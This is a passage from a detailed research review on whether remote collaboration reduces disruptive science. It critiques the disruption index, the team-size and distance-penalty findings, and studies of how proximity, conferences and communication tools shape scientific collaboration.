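Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from papers by larger teams until their lists were as short as those of single-author papers, and then recalculated every disruption score. Disruption had fallen with team size, but now it rose, whether they counted citations for 2, 5, 10, 20 or 30 years, so the choice of citation window cannot explain the reversal.

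Random deletion may overcorrect. An author who cites only 20 works will probably choose the 20 most relevant, but randomly deleting half of a list of 40 removes about half of the most relevant ones. Later papers are then less likely to cite any of the remaining references, so the paper's disruption score rises for a reason unrelated to the work. Huang and Xie say that the exercise diagnoses a measurement problem and does not identify the cause of the team-size pattern. Half of the 60 final multiverse models adjust for the length of the reference list statistically rather than by deletion, and large teams still have a small disadvantage in at least 28 of those 30.

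The original team-size result therefore looks like an unreliable guide to policy. Any disadvantage of large teams is small, and reasonable changes to the method can remove or reverse it.

### Does the index recognise breakthroughs?

A flawed measure could still be useful if it gave high scores to work that experts consider important. Park and colleagues report that Nobel-winning papers average 0.131, compared with 0.040 for all papers. The 2019 team-size study also compared 877 Nobel papers with a control group.

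Huang and Xie ran a broader test using six sets of recognised papers. For each set, they calculated how often a randomly chosen recognised paper would outscore a randomly chosen ordinary one. With a perfect measure this would happen every time, and with guessing it would happen half the time. They also tested their own index, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results, so that a longer reference list doesn't automatically lower the score.

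| Recognised papers | Number of papers | Disruption index | One reference at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award (computer science) | 38 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Nobel Prize | 468 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Lasker Awards (biomedicine) | 99 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Test of Time awards (computer science) | 276 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| *Physical Review* milestones | 270 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| *Science* Breakthroughs of the Year | 318 | 0.26 | 0.95 |

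The standard index does fairly well on Nobel papers, but on the last two sets it does worse than guessing. Some prizes reward discoveries that complete a line of work instead of displacing it, so a measure of displacement shouldn't match every set. But a score of 0.26 means ordinary papers outscored *Science*'s breakthroughs about three times out of four. A study that uses this index has not measured breakthroughs in the sense scientists usually give the word.

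The new index looks much better, but probably not only because it detects disruption. Suppose a paper has one reference, which 100 later papers cite. Suppose also that 5 per cent of the papers citing the focal paper cite this reference too. If 1,000 papers cite the focal paper, its score is (950 − 50) / (950 + 50 + 50), or 0.86. If only 20 do, the score is (19 − 1) / (19 + 1 + 99), or 0.15. The share of citing papers that omit the reference is the same in both cases. The index therefore gives higher scores to heavily cited papers, and prize-winning papers are usually heavily cited. Huang and Xie showed that the length of reference lists can't by itself explain the results in the table, but popularity could explain some of them.

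In Lin and colleagues' raw data, citations rise with the distance between authors. The new index might therefore rank distributed teams above colocated ones simply because their papers get more citations. Such a reversal would not prove that distance helps.

Another variant changes what counts as relying on earlier work. The standard index puts a later paper in n_j if it cites the focal paper and at least one of its references. The variant requires at least five, because a single shared reference may be cited out of habit. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* cites six validation studies in which this stricter version did at least as well as the original and often better. In its own sample, the average score is −0.0056 with the standard index and 0.0026 with the stricter one. Because the average changes sign with the definition, zero has no special meaning as a boundary between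 disruptive papers and the rest.

### Do distributed teams cite more?

No study seems to have compared the reference lists of distributed and colocated teams of the same size. The lists might differ because members from two groups may each want to cite their own group's work, and because distributed teams more often mix disciplines and so may need to cite more than one literature. But a colocated group with a long shared history could also fill its list with its own papers.

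Team size alone would create only a small difference in the length of reference lists. In Huang and Xie's data for the 2010s, papers by four authors had 34.7 references on average and papers by five had 35.3. Distributed teams have about one more member than colocated ones, so their lists would be roughly half a reference longer. Lin and colleagues already control for team size, which should remove most of that difference.

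A small difference in the number of references may be enough to explain the adjusted penalty, which is only 0.86 percentage points. In the invented example, where a later paper has a 6 per cent chance of citing each reference, a paper that receives a single citation has a 29.0 per cent chance of scoring above zero if it has 20 references and a 27.3 per cent chance if it has 21. One extra reference lowers that chance by 1.7 points, so an average difference of half a reference would produce a gap about as large as the whole adjusted penalty. The real effect is probably smaller, because people tend to cite related works together, and a later paper that cites the extra reference will often have cited one of the others anyway. Even so, a difference of one or two references could plausibly explain much of the penalty.

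### The nearest thing to a re-estimate

Nobody appears to have repeated Lin and colleagues' analysis while balancing or controlling for reference counts. The closest is *Knowledge Independence Breeds Disruption but Limits Recognition* (Yu, Rahwan and Jia, 2025), which includes distance only as one of several controls. Yu and colleagues studied whether papers are more disruptive when their references don't cite one another, a property they call knowledge independence. A paper that joins two unconnected literatures has much more of it than one that builds on a single, closely linked body of work.

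Their fullest regression covers 9.9 million papers and controls for reference count, citations, team size, field, publication year and several properties of the references. An increase of one standard deviation in team distance is still associated with a fall of 0.023 standard deviations in disruption. The coefficient for reference count is almost the same size, at 0.021, while the one for team size is only 0.003.

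This is the best available evidence that list length doesn't explain the whole distance result. Yu and colleagues' main measure also leaves out n_k, so dilution cannot affect it, and they control for each publication year, which Lin and colleagues do not. But they hold knowledge independence constant, and distributed teams tend to have less of it. If distance leads teams to draw on more closely linked work, the regression leaves out part of the harm from distance.

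But their regression differs from the earlier one in two ways. The Web of Science data had no coordinates, so they placed each team on a six-step scale, from members in one department to members in different countries. A team spread across departments of one university ranks as more distant than a team in a single department, although Lin and colleagues would count both as colocated. The regression also has no author fixed effects, so it compares different people. In Lin and colleagues' data, controlling for the author removed over 40 per cent of the remaining gap for papers.

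Its control for reference count may also be too simple. It assumes that each extra reference has the same effect, but Huang and Xie find that the score falls steeply up to about 30 references and then levels off. If most of the difference between colocated and distributed teams is among papers with short reference lists, a linear control would remove too little of that difference. Yu and colleagues did not set out to estimate the distance penalty, so they had little reason to test this.

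### What a proper re-estimate would have to show

A proper re-estimate would use the papers, distances and author fixed effects from Lin and colleagues' analysis, but drop records with no references or implausibly few. It would control for each publication year and compare papers with the same number of references, without assuming that the index changes linearly with that number. It should also try the stricter version of the index and count at least ten years of citations. The longer window might increase the estimated penalty for remote teams if colocated teams' papers take longer to be recognised, as small teams' papers seem to.

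If the penalty stayed near 0.9 points after controlling for the length of the reference list, list length would no longer be a serious objection. If the penalty vanished, the interpretation would depend on why distributed teams cite more. Each member may add a few favourites to a list that was already complete, in which case controlling for length gives the right answer. But teams who can't talk easily may instead stick to established problems, which have more earlier work to cite. The longer list would then be part of how distance makes their work less disruptive, and controlling for it would hide a real effect.

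The same difficulty affects the team-size dispute. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* gives the example of the paper that introduced the h-index, a measure of a researcher's output and citations. That paper started a new line of research and cited only six works, perhaps because there was little to cite. The analysis therefore includes models both with and without reference counts. A re-estimate of the distance penalty should do the same, and should also examine the extra references. A few of the team's own earlier papers would suggest habit, while many papers on one established problem would suggest that the team had chosen safer work.

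Until someone does this, the reversal of the team-size result is a reason for caution about the distance penalty but does not refute it. The adjusted penalty is so small that a fault in the index could have produced it, but Yu and colleagues' regression suggests that at least some of it would remain. Two of Lin and colleagues' other findings do not use the index. Distributed teams introduce new scientific concepts less often, and the same people help to conceive the research less often when they work in a distributed team. Longer reference lists cannot explain either finding, though the differences between people and projects still might.

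## Whether better communication tools have removed the penalty

The estimates so far average over decades in which researchers went from airmail to shared documents and video calls. If distributed teams do worse because their members find it hard to talk, the penalty should have shrunk as talking got easier. In *Disrupting Science*, Chen, Frey and Presidente report that it did, and that distributed teams were more disruptive after 2015. But the *Nature* study that Frey later co-wrote with Lin and Wu reports a penalty in every period.

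### Following one team through a split

*Disrupting Science* uses the same database as Lin and colleagues and covers 12.9 million teams that published between 1961 and 2020. It treats a team as colocated if all its authors list the same institution, so co-authors at two universities in one city count as distributed. A team counts as disruptive in a given year if the average disruption index of its papers that year is in the top tenth of the whole sample.

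Chen, Frey and Presidente define a team as an exact list of authors, so anyone who joins or leaves creates a new team. If two chemists publish together at one university and continue after one takes a job elsewhere, team fixed effects compare the pair's later papers with their earlier ones. The model also controls for each field in each year, which is much finer than Lin and colleagues' single split at the year 2000.

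Without any controls, 12.2 per cent of colocated teams are disruptive, compared with 6.9 per cent of distributed ones, a gap of 5.3 percentage points. Comparing teams only with others in the same field and year reduces the gap to 2.0 points. Comparing the same team when colocated and when distributed reduces it to 0.6 points, from a base of about 10 per cent. The VoxEU column on *Disrupting Science* puts the loss when a team splits at around 2 points, but that is the gap between different teams, not the 0.6-point loss within the same team.

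A fall of 0.6 percentage points from 10 per cent is a relative fall of about 6 per cent, close to the 4.4 per cent that Lin and colleagues found for papers after their own adjustments. The two studies therefore roughly agree on the average effect over sixty years. But only 13 per cent of the teams in *Disrupting Science* published in more than one year, so the within-team figure describes unusually stable groups.

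The paper also estimates the effect year by year around the split. Teams show no unusual trend in the years before they split, which makes it more plausible that the split caused the later decline. The chance of disruptive work falls by 0.9 points in the year of the split and is then statistically indistinguishable from its old level for two years. It is 2.1 points lower in the third year and 2.7 points lower in the fourth.

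That pattern is odd if distance causes the penalty. Papers published in the year of a move usually report work the team did while still together, so they should show the smallest penalty. The fourth-year figure is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.2 to 5.2 points, and it depends on the few groups still publishing with an identical author list. Such teams become less disruptive with age anyway, by 0.9 points for each further year in which they publish. Controlling for this cuts the overall within-team penalty from 0.6 to 0.4 points, but the year-by-year estimates don't include that control.

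Chen, Frey and Presidente also misread another figure in the paper. A logit model, which suits yes-or-no outcomes, gives a coefficient of −0.152 for distributed teams. The coefficient is in log odds, so it means that the odds of disruptive work fall by about 14 per cent. For a team with a 10 per cent chance of disruptive work, that chance would fall by roughly 1.3 percentage points. They describe the coefficient as a fall of 15 percentage points, which is impossible for a team that starts at 10 per cent.

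### The reversal and its proposed cause

When Chen, Frey and Presidente let the effect differ by period, it is negative before 1990, in the 1990s and in the 2000s. It is slightly positive but indistinguishable from zero for 2010 to 2020, and positive and significant for 2015 to 2020 alone. They present these results in a chart with 90 per cent intervals, a looser standard than the usual 95, and give no table of the estimates. The VoxEU column says the gap reverses after 2010, but the evidence for a reversal comes only from 2015 to 2020.

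They credit the change to new software. Zoom and Google Drive launched in 2012, Slack in 2013 and Overleaf, which lets several authors edit one scientific document, in 2014. These dates match the change only loosely, because a paper from 2015 may report a project that began in 2012, and laboratories may have adopted a tool well after its launch.

To test the explanation, they looked at broadband subscriptions per person in the countries where a team's members worked. In their model, a distributed team in countries with no broadband has a penalty of 1.0 points, and each additional subscription per person reduces the penalty by 1.6 points (a coefficient of 0.016, with a standard error of 0.010). They mark this effect as significant at the 10 per cent level, although the rounded figures fall just short of that threshold.

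Even if the estimate is exactly right, better broadband cannot explain the reversal. The estimate implies a penalty of about 0.7 points at the average in the data, 0.167 subscriptions per person, and almost exactly zero at the highest value, 0.617. Broadband could therefore have closed the gap in the best-connected countries, but not put distributed teams ahead. It also spread over the same years in most countries, so the test can't separate its effect from anything else that changed for distributed teams. And national subscription counts are a poor measure of the connection inside a university.

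Chen, Frey and Presidente also tested whether it matters where people move. If one of our two chemists leaves for a stronger department, she can try the pair's ideas on her new colleagues and use good tools to pass on what she hears. The researchers used a university ranking to identify teams whose members' average institutional ranking had improved. Before 2010, splitting up did harm whether or not a member had moved somewhere better. From 2010, the estimate for distributed teams with an improved ranking is 2.8 points higher, with a standard error of about 1.1.

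This result is statistically stronger than the one for broadband, but it has at least two other explanations. The regression table lists no separate term for how distributed teams in general changed after 2010, so some of the 2.8 points may be unrelated to better departments. Strong departments also hire people whose work is already going well, so the pair might have become more disruptive without help from the new colleagues.

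### Why the *Nature* study disagrees

Lin and colleagues conclude that distributed teams are less likely to produce disruptive ideas "despite striking improvements in digital technology in recent years". Their regressions hardly test this, because they allow for only one change in the penalty, in 2000, before any of the tools in question existed.

| | *Disrupting Science* | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
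| Colocated | Same institution | Same city |
| Disruptive | Top tenth of the index | Index above zero |
| Main comparison | The same set of authors | The same author in different teams |
| Control for time | Each field in each year | Before or after 2000 |
| Latest period tested | 2015 to 2020 | After 2000 |

Lin and colleagues found a smaller penalty for papers after 2000, 0.78 points, but this is an average over twenty years, and the penalty could easily have turned into an advantage during that time. For example, if 60 per cent of these papers appeared before 2015 and had a penalty of 1.5 points, and the other 40 per cent had an advantage of 0.3, the average penalty would be exactly 0.78. The penalty they found for patents did not clearly change, and *Disrupting Science* has no patent data to compare with it.

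Lin and colleagues also plot the raw gap by period, and in that plot the penalty appears to grow after 2000. They attribute this to teams getting larger over the same years. *Disrupting Science* uses team fixed effects, which rule out changes in team size as an explanation because each team's size is constant.

The different meanings of "colocated" probably matter less. The institutional rule classes 42 per cent of teams as distributed, and the city rule 32 per cent. Much of the difference is likely to be teams spread over two institutions in one city, whose members can easily meet in person. Counting these teams as distributed should make the penalty look smaller, but it would produce an advantage only if they did better than teams within one institution.

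The threshold is a more serious matter. Chen, Frey and Presidente set one bar for all sixty years, and the share of teams that clear it has fallen since 1961. Falling numbers can create a reversal where nothing about distance has changed. Imagine some teams that are always colocated and others that are always distributed and half as disruptive, for reasons unrelated to distance:

| | Disruptive, early period | Disruptive, late period | Fall |
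|---|---|---|---|
| Always colocated | 20% | 4% | 16 points |
| Always distributed | 10% | 2% | 8 points |

The distributed teams are half as disruptive in both periods. In a linear model with team fixed effects, the general decline is the same number of points for every team. The distributed teams lost 8 points fewer, so the difference would appear as a gain from being distributed in the late period. Without team fixed effects, the gap would shrink towards zero but would not change sign. The description of the period chart doesn't make clear whether Chen, Frey and Presidente used team fixed effects. They repeated their overall estimate with a separate threshold for each field and year and again found a penalty of 0.6 points, but they don't report estimates by period using those thresholds.

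The reversal also appears in the papers that had the least time to collect citations. A 2018 paper had only two or three years of citations in this database, and the team-size dispute showed that a short citation window can change the sign of a result. If distributed teams' papers get noticed sooner, perhaps because their authors have colleagues in two places, more of them will have reached the top tenth by the time the data end. *Disrupting Science* finds that a team's papers receive about 6 per cent fewer citations after the team splits, which counts against this explanation. But that figure covers all sixty years and measures total citations, not how quickly they came.

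Both studies may also be right about different teams, if video calls are enough to keep an old partnership going but are a poor way to start one. Chen, Frey and Presidente's within-team comparisons follow groups who worked together well enough to publish repeatedly. Lin and colleagues include people who wrote one paper with a distant partner and never worked with that partner again.

Frey and his co-authors do not seem to have explained the conflict. In 2022 Frey told the Oxford Martin School that as people learned to succeed with remote work, "productivity seems set to surge". In their preprint, Frey, Lin and Wu thank Presidente for comments but do not cite his earlier paper with Frey. A reader raised the contradiction in a comment under RealKM's *Teams aren't as innovative when they collaborate remotely* (2024), and the site replied that neither the *Nature* paper nor its press release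 mentions the reversal. An opinion piece in Fortune (2024) treats the reversal as a follow-up to the *Nature* study, completed in January 2023. But the working paper that reports the reversal is dated April 2022, so it can't be a correction based on the *Nature* results.

The penalty has plausibly shrunk in recent decades, since both studies find a smaller one for papers. The case for a reversal is much weaker, because it depends on six years of recent papers and a threshold that could have produced it artificially. Repeating the period estimates with later citations would be an easy and informative check, but nobody appears to have done it, although papers from 2015 to 2020 have now had between six and eleven years to collect citations.

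The closest evidence with data from after 2020 points against a reversal. Physics World's *Remote work expands collaboration networks but reduces research impact, study suggests* (2025) describes an analysis of academics before, during and after the pandemic. Those who switched to hybrid working and remote collaboration did less impactful research, even though they had all the tools that supposedly caused the reversal. However, the analysis measured impact rather than disruption, and it concerns people who changed how they worked during the upheaval of the pandemic.

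### Older tests of whether distance matters less

Economists had asked similar questions about earlier technology, though they measured other outcomes. Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb's *Restructuring Research* (2008) studied Bitnet, a network that carried email between universities in the 1980s. Using papers in seven engineering journals, it found that universities collaborated more after they joined. Middle-ranked universities benefited most, largely by working more with top-ranked ones.

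The gain was greatest for pairs of universities that were already near each other. Email seems to have helped people who met in person do more between meetings. If it had replaced meetings, it should have helped distant pairs most, because nearby researchers could already meet. *Disrupting Science* cites the Bitnet study for the view that online contact adds to the value of being nearby rather than replacing it.

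In *Are Elite Universities Losing Their Competitive Edge?* (2009), E. Han Kim, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales tested whether working at an elite university makes professors more productive. They followed economics and finance professors who had at some point worked at a top-25 university, and used the professors' moves between universities to separate the effect of the university from individual ability. Elite universities raised productivity in the 1970s, but the effect weakened in the 1980s and had disappeared by the 1990s. They attribute the decline to physical access to productive colleagues becoming less important.

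That change came long before Zoom or Slack, in a field where most people need little more than data and a computer. It also concerns how much professors published. *Disrupting Science* still found a remote-collaboration penalty for disruptive work in the 2000s, so better communication tools may have made it easier to be productive far from the best departments well before they helped produce breakthroughs, if they ever did.

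*Geography, Ties, and Knowledge Flows* (Keith Head, Yao Amber Li and Asier Minondo, 2019) examines which papers mathematicians cite. Mathematicians are less likely to cite work from far away. About half of this effect disappears after accounting for personal ties, such as having written a paper together, worked in the same department or shared a doctoral adviser. The rest faded over time and was no longer statistically significant after 2004.

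The ties did not become less important, and they mattered most for papers that were new or less prominent, which a reader is unlikely to come across by chance. A mathematician can now download any paper from anywhere, but she still has to learn that it exists and is worth reading, often from people she once worked beside.

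## How researchers meet their collaborators

Studies based on the disruption index compare only teams that published. Distance may also do harm earlier, by keeping people who would have worked well together from meeting, and databases of papers don't record the teams that never formed. To study this effect, economists list pairs of researchers who could have worked together, then count how many did after an outside event brought them closer or kept them apart.

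### Why a partner is hard to find

Search costs are the time and effort it takes to find a suitable collaborator. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (2017), point out that a researcher needs to know a lot about a possible partner: whether their skills fit together, what the partner currently wants to work on, what equipment and money they have, when they are free, and whether the two would get on. A list of publications contains very little of this information.

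Video calls do little to help researchers find collaborators, because people only arrange a call with someone they already think is worth talking to. Chance meetings don't require that judgment, and people lost them when the pandemic closed their offices. Suppose a biologist keeps throwing away measurements because of a pattern of noise she can't explain, and an astronomer two floors up removes the same pattern from his images every week. She wouldn't look for him, because she doesn't know astronomers have solved her problem, but he might hear her complain about it in the lunch queue.

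Conference schedules provide some evidence that people learn things they weren't looking for. iSchools' *Knowledge Diffusion at Academic Conferences* describes a study of attendees who marked the talks they liked in an online tool. Some of those talks overlapped, so attendees couldn't see them all. They later cited papers from the talks without a clash about 50 per cent more often than papers from the talks that overlapped, and a sizeable part of what they learned was unplanned.

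The difficulty of finding collaborators might also help explain why members of distributed teams are less likely to help conceive the research. If distant co-authors mostly find each other through published papers, they will choose each other for skills those papers already show. This is a guess, but a survey of how co-authors first met could test it.

### Shared buildings

In the 1970s Thomas Allen, a management researcher, found that engineers communicate much less as the distance between their desks grows, a pattern now called the Allen curve. Seating plans could produce this pattern, because managers put people who need to talk near each other, and those people would probably talk more than others wherever they sat.

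Asbestos removal on the Jussieu campus in Paris allowed a better test. France banned asbestos from public buildings, and from 1997 a separate public body moved the campus's laboratories in five waves over 17 years. The laboratories often had short notice and little say in where they went, so many got neighbours they would not have chosen. *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) uses 39,527 papers published between 1980 and 2010 to follow 35,805 pairs of laboratories. The moves brought 383 pairs into the same building and separated 248 that had shared one.

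Once two laboratories shared a building, their chance of publishing together in a given year rose by 1.46 percentage points. That increase is about three and a half times the average rate for all pairs, which is 0.4 per cent a year. A pair that began at the average would still have less than a 2 per cent chance each year.

The average pair of laboratories was only 170 metres apart, and Lin and colleagues, who count researchers in the same city as colocated, would have counted every pair on the campus. That definition is very loose if a few hundred metres can determine who works with whom.

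The relocations weren't random, but it's unlikely that joint papers increased because influential laboratories had arranged to sit beside partners they already had in mind. If that were the reason, the increase should have started before the move, and it started only about two years after.

Catalini argues that most of the effect came from laboratories that knew little of each other's work. The chance of a joint paper rose by 1.8 percentage points for pairs whose papers had few keywords in common, and by 0.6 for pairs with more in common. That fits the theory, since the effort of finding a collaborator should matter most to people who don't read the same journals or go to the same conferences. But both estimates are so imprecise that the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

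Sharing a building also changed how often joint papers were cited. In years when a pair published together, it led to an average of 0.43 more papers in the most-cited quarter for their fields and 0.39 fewer in the next quarter down. Catalini attributes this to joint work being easier between neighbours. Two neighbouring groups will try weak ideas they wouldn't have tried from across campus, and they will also put more hours into good ones. The results should therefore vary more, with more failures as well as more successes.

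The extra successes appear in the data, but the rise in the least-cited quarter is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, perhaps because the worst projects never reach a journal. The sample is also small. It has 627 pairs that published together in fewer than two years each on average, and a pair with only one such year can't be used to measure change.

Five or more years after two laboratories moved into the same building, the works they cited were also 20 per cent more similar, even excluding their joint papers. Laboratories that the moves had separated became less similar. This complicates the case for permanent proximity, because two groups that have read the same papers for years have fewer unfamiliar ideas to offer each other. Catalini suggests that separated laboratories may later produce more original combinations of ideas. If he is right, an institution might gain more from rearranging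 its offices occasionally than from finding the best permanent layout.

### Brief meetings and cheaper travel

Most researchers can't work near every potential collaborator, but they can go to meetings. Boudreau and colleagues ran the only randomised experiment in this group of studies, which tested the effect of one meeting at Harvard Medical School in 2012.

The school offered up to $800,000 in grants for new uses of medical imaging, and applicants had to attend one of three evening events. Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned the 402 participants to rooms of about 30 to 40 people. For 90 minutes, half the people in each room stood beside posters of their ideas while the others walked around, and then they swapped. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with all the participants' posters and contact details. People in different rooms therefore had the same written information about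 each other as people in the same room, but they had no chance to talk during the session.

Of the 19,962 pairs who attended on the same night but in different rooms, 33 (0.16 per cent) applied for a grant together. Of the 6,702 pairs in the same room, 19 (0.28 per cent) did. The rate was about 75 per cent higher for pairs in the same room, even though the attendees already worked in one hospital system and could look each other up in an online directory.

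The effect is about eight extra pairs. Boudreau and colleagues give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 112 per cent for the increase, but their basic estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level, which normally means the 95 per cent interval includes zero. The experiment is good evidence that a short conversation can start a collaboration, but we can't reliably estimate from it how often this happens.

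Hurricane Isaac created a natural experiment with far more people. In August 2012 it led the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before the start. The programme was already public, so Campos, Leon and McQuillin (*Lost in the Storm*, 2018) could identify who had been due to take part. They compared the change in those people's later collaboration with the change among participants in a similar Midwest meeting that had gone ahead that April. Their data cover both meetings from 2009 to 2012 and include 17,467 academics.

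The cancellation lowered a person's chance of later writing a paper with another participant by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16 per cent. The count leaves out people who were already co-authors on a paper in the programme. Collaborations between institutions fell, while those within one institution did not clearly change. We would expect this pattern if conferences introduce people who have no other way to meet.

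Chai and Freeman (2019), in *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery*, studied a smaller and more intense kind of meeting, the Gordon Research Conference, which brings about 80 to 150 scientists to a remote site for a week and leaves time free in the afternoons for conversation. They followed 1,254 attendees of 15 of these conferences in biology between 1992 and 1995, and compared them with similar researchers who did not go.

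Attending the conference raised collaboration with other attendees by 9.4 per cent among people who had never written a paper with anyone else there, and by 19.5 per cent among those who had. For the first group, 9.4 per cent means roughly a tenth of a joint paper per person per year. It can't be a percentage increase in joint papers, because this group started from zero, so Chai and Freeman used the logarithm of one plus the number of joint papers.

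Neither a cancellation nor random assignment determined who attended these conferences, and people often attend because they want new collaborators. To correct for this, Chai and Freeman predicted attendance from how far away someone lived, how long they had been publishing and how closely they resembled the typical attendee. This works only if those three things affect collaboration solely through attendance. That seems doubtful, since a scientist's career stage surely affects how often she takes on new co-authors whether or not she attends. The result also depends on the method. Without this correction, the effect for people with no earlier ties is more than a hundred times as large, and when Chai and Freeman combine people with and without earlier ties, they find no significant effect. I would put much less weight on this study than on the hurricane evidence.

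Cheaper travel also seems to encourage collaboration. Campos and colleagues cite work by Catalini, Christian Fons-Rosen and Patrick Gaulé, who found this effect when air fares fell. But lower fares make it easier both to meet new collaborators and to visit existing ones, so this evidence can't show by itself whether distance stops people from finding each other or makes it harder to work together once they have.

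### Who gains from meeting

These studies differ on who benefits. At Jussieu, the gain seemed to come from laboratories in unfamiliar fields. At Harvard, it came from people who already had a lot in common. Of the 19 pairs who met in the same room and applied together, 11 worked in the same clinical area, compared with 9 of the 33 pairs from different rooms. The political scientists who lost most from the cancellation also worked on the same broad theme, although this result weakens when Campos and colleagues include only those certain to attend.

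The length of contact might explain the difference. Two neurologists can find a shared problem in 90 minutes because they already know the same concepts and terms. A neurologist and a physicist may need months of talking over lunch before either understands what the other could contribute. If so, conferences are a good way to find collaborators in one's own field but a poor substitute for working near people from other fields.

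Chance could also explain it, since all these comparisons split small samples into even smaller ones. *Collocation and Scientific Collaboration*, a 2012 draft of the Harvard study, reported a stronger effect for previous co-authors and for pairs that included a woman. Neither difference is statistically significant in the published version.

Career stage may matter too. Junior researchers at the Gordon conferences were 64 per cent more likely than senior ones to form collaborations with other attendees. Chai and Freeman argue that this is because established scientists already know many of the people they want to work with, and everyone already knows them. Attendees who lived further from the venue formed fewer collaborations, so attending does not entirely make up for living far away.

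### More research, or different partners?

The percentages in these studies are easy to misread because they measure different things. After the hurricane, a person's chance of working with anyone from the conference fell by 16 per cent. At Harvard, the chance that a particular pair would apply for a grant together rose by 75 per cent. For any particular pair of political scientists, the chance of a later collaboration was only about six in 100,000.

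Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* reports that the political scientists whose meeting was cancelled should have produced 624 joint papers but published only 548. Campos and colleagues counted pairs of people, not papers, and a paper by three participants contains three pairs. More importantly, they found no clear change in the total number of papers that participants published. The estimates suggest that people wrote slightly fewer papers with others from the cancelled meeting and slightly more with everyone else, though neither change is statistically significant.

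At Jussieu, too, laboratories did more of their collaborative work with their new neighbours during the moves, but they cut back more sharply on work with laboratories elsewhere on campus. Overall, a larger share of their collaboration stayed inside the laboratory. Researchers have limited time, so a new project with the person next door often replaces one with somebody else. The pattern at Jussieu fits this explanation, though Catalini warns that the comparison is only descriptive.

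The harm from never meeting therefore depends on how much better the missing partner would have been than the one a researcher found instead. A little evidence on this comes from political science. When people from the cancelled meeting published together, their papers appeared in journals ranked on average five places lower than the journals that published people whose conference took place. Campos and colleagues think conferences help academics find better-suited partners outside their usual circle. In support, they found that after conferences that took place, a person's co-authors were less likely to have written papers with one another.

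Boudreau and colleagues found that, at Harvard, reviewers gave similar scores to applications from pairs who had met in the same room and from pairs who hadn't. They did not follow the projects to publication.

These findings provide little evidence about breakthroughs. Being in the most-cited quarter is a weak sign of an important idea, and journal rank is an even weaker one. None of the studies measured whether the new partnerships displaced earlier work or introduced new concepts.

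The difficulty of finding collaborators also can't explain the distance penalty that Chen, Frey and Presidente found when they compared the same team before and after it split across locations, because the members had already found each other. If science loses some breakthroughs because potential collaborators never meet, that loss is additional to the penalty, and none of the estimates so far include it. It could be larger than the penalty, or close to zero if most people find an equally good partner somewhere else.

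### Whether one meeting is enough

Boudreau and colleagues also found that pairs from the same hospital were more likely to apply together, and that the effect of sharing a room for 90 minutes was about a third as large as the effect of sharing a hospital. The comparison is loose, because people from one hospital may apply together because the hospital hired them to work on related problems. The hospital figure therefore can't be attributed to proximity alone. Applications were also due only a few weeks after the events, so the experiment doesn't show whether the partnerships lasted.

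Better evidence on duration comes from the panels that review grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health. *The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows* compares pairs of scientists whose terms on a panel overlapped with pairs whose terms didn't. Scientists who served together cited each other more. The effect lasted for up to ten years and was larger for pairs who had met more often. If meetings only made people aware of each other's work, the first one should have produced nearly all of the effect. The benefit of repeated meetings suggests that people also need to get to know each other, and that one conference trip is worth less than several. However, the study measured citations, and citing a colleague takes far less commitment than starting a project with one.

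Matt Clancy, who reviews research on innovation in his newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, concludes that being physically close matters a great deal for starting and consolidating relationships but much less afterwards. He relies partly on Catalini's study of Jussieu, which found no significant fall in collaboration between laboratories that the moves had separated.

That finding is weaker than it sounds. In one of Catalini's models, joint papers become slightly more likely after separation, while in another their number falls by 36 per cent. The second estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of two thirds to a rise of nearly a fifth. The separated laboratories also tended to work in related fields, so their researchers may have kept meeting at seminars and conferences. They were still on the same campus, Jussieu, a few minutes' walk apart. A pair in Paris and Nairobi would find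 it much harder to keep collaborating.

The papers that separated laboratories did write together were less often among the most cited. In years when a separated pair published together, it produced 0.34 fewer papers in the top quarter by citations than before, a drop nearly as large as the gain other pairs got from moving together. Catalini attributes this to the difficulty of working together at a distance, which remains even when the partners know each other well. Two people who meet at a conference still face this difficulty once they return home to develop the idea.

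## How distance affects thinking and coordination inside a team

Distance might make it harder for two researchers who have agreed to work together to turn a rough idea into a finished project. They might misunderstand each other and fail to coordinate, or they might be less inventive over video. The evidence on coordination comes mostly from observing real teams, while the best evidence on inventiveness comes from randomised experiments.

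### Conditions for working apart

*Distance Matters*, by the psychologists Gary and Judith Olson (2000), draws on more than ten years of laboratory and field research, much of it their own. They call people colocated only if their desks are within a 30-metre walk of each other. Lin and colleagues count two authors in the same city as colocated, but those authors could easily work farther apart than that. The Olsons concluded that a distant team has a chance of succeeding if it has enough common ground, loosely coupled work, and members who are ready both to collaborate and to use the technology.

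Common ground is the knowledge that people share and know they share. A chemist can tell her lab mate that the sample "did the same thing as on Tuesday", but a partner abroad doesn't know what happened on Tuesday. People also build common ground as they talk, by noticing a frown and explaining again. In lab experiments, people who shared a language and culture worked well over audio alone. Pairs from different countries who spoke English as a second language did better at reconciling two slightly different maps when they could also see each other. So video seems to help most when people have little in common.

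Coupling is the amount and kind of communication that work needs. Tightly coupled work is ambiguous and its parts depend on each other, so people have to discuss it often. Loosely coupled work has fewer dependencies, or is routine enough that everyone knows what to do.

Suppose six laboratories want to measure air pollution in six cities. Once they have agreed on an instrument and a protocol, each can work for months without asking the others anything, and a mistake in Lima doesn't affect the readings in Delhi. Suppose instead that two laboratories want to build a new pollution sensor, one working on the chemistry and the other on the electronics. A better coating changes the signal, so the sensor needs a different amplifier, but the new amplifier heats the coating. Neither laboratory can finish its part first, and each needs to know within a day what the other has tried. Olson and Olson's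 theory predicts that distance will cause much less trouble for the survey than for the sensor project.

Most projects have stages of both kinds. The six laboratories still had to decide what to measure, and they might have done that best in one room. Olson and Olson describe a similar pattern in writing a paper, where coauthors plan intensively together, then draft and revise apart.

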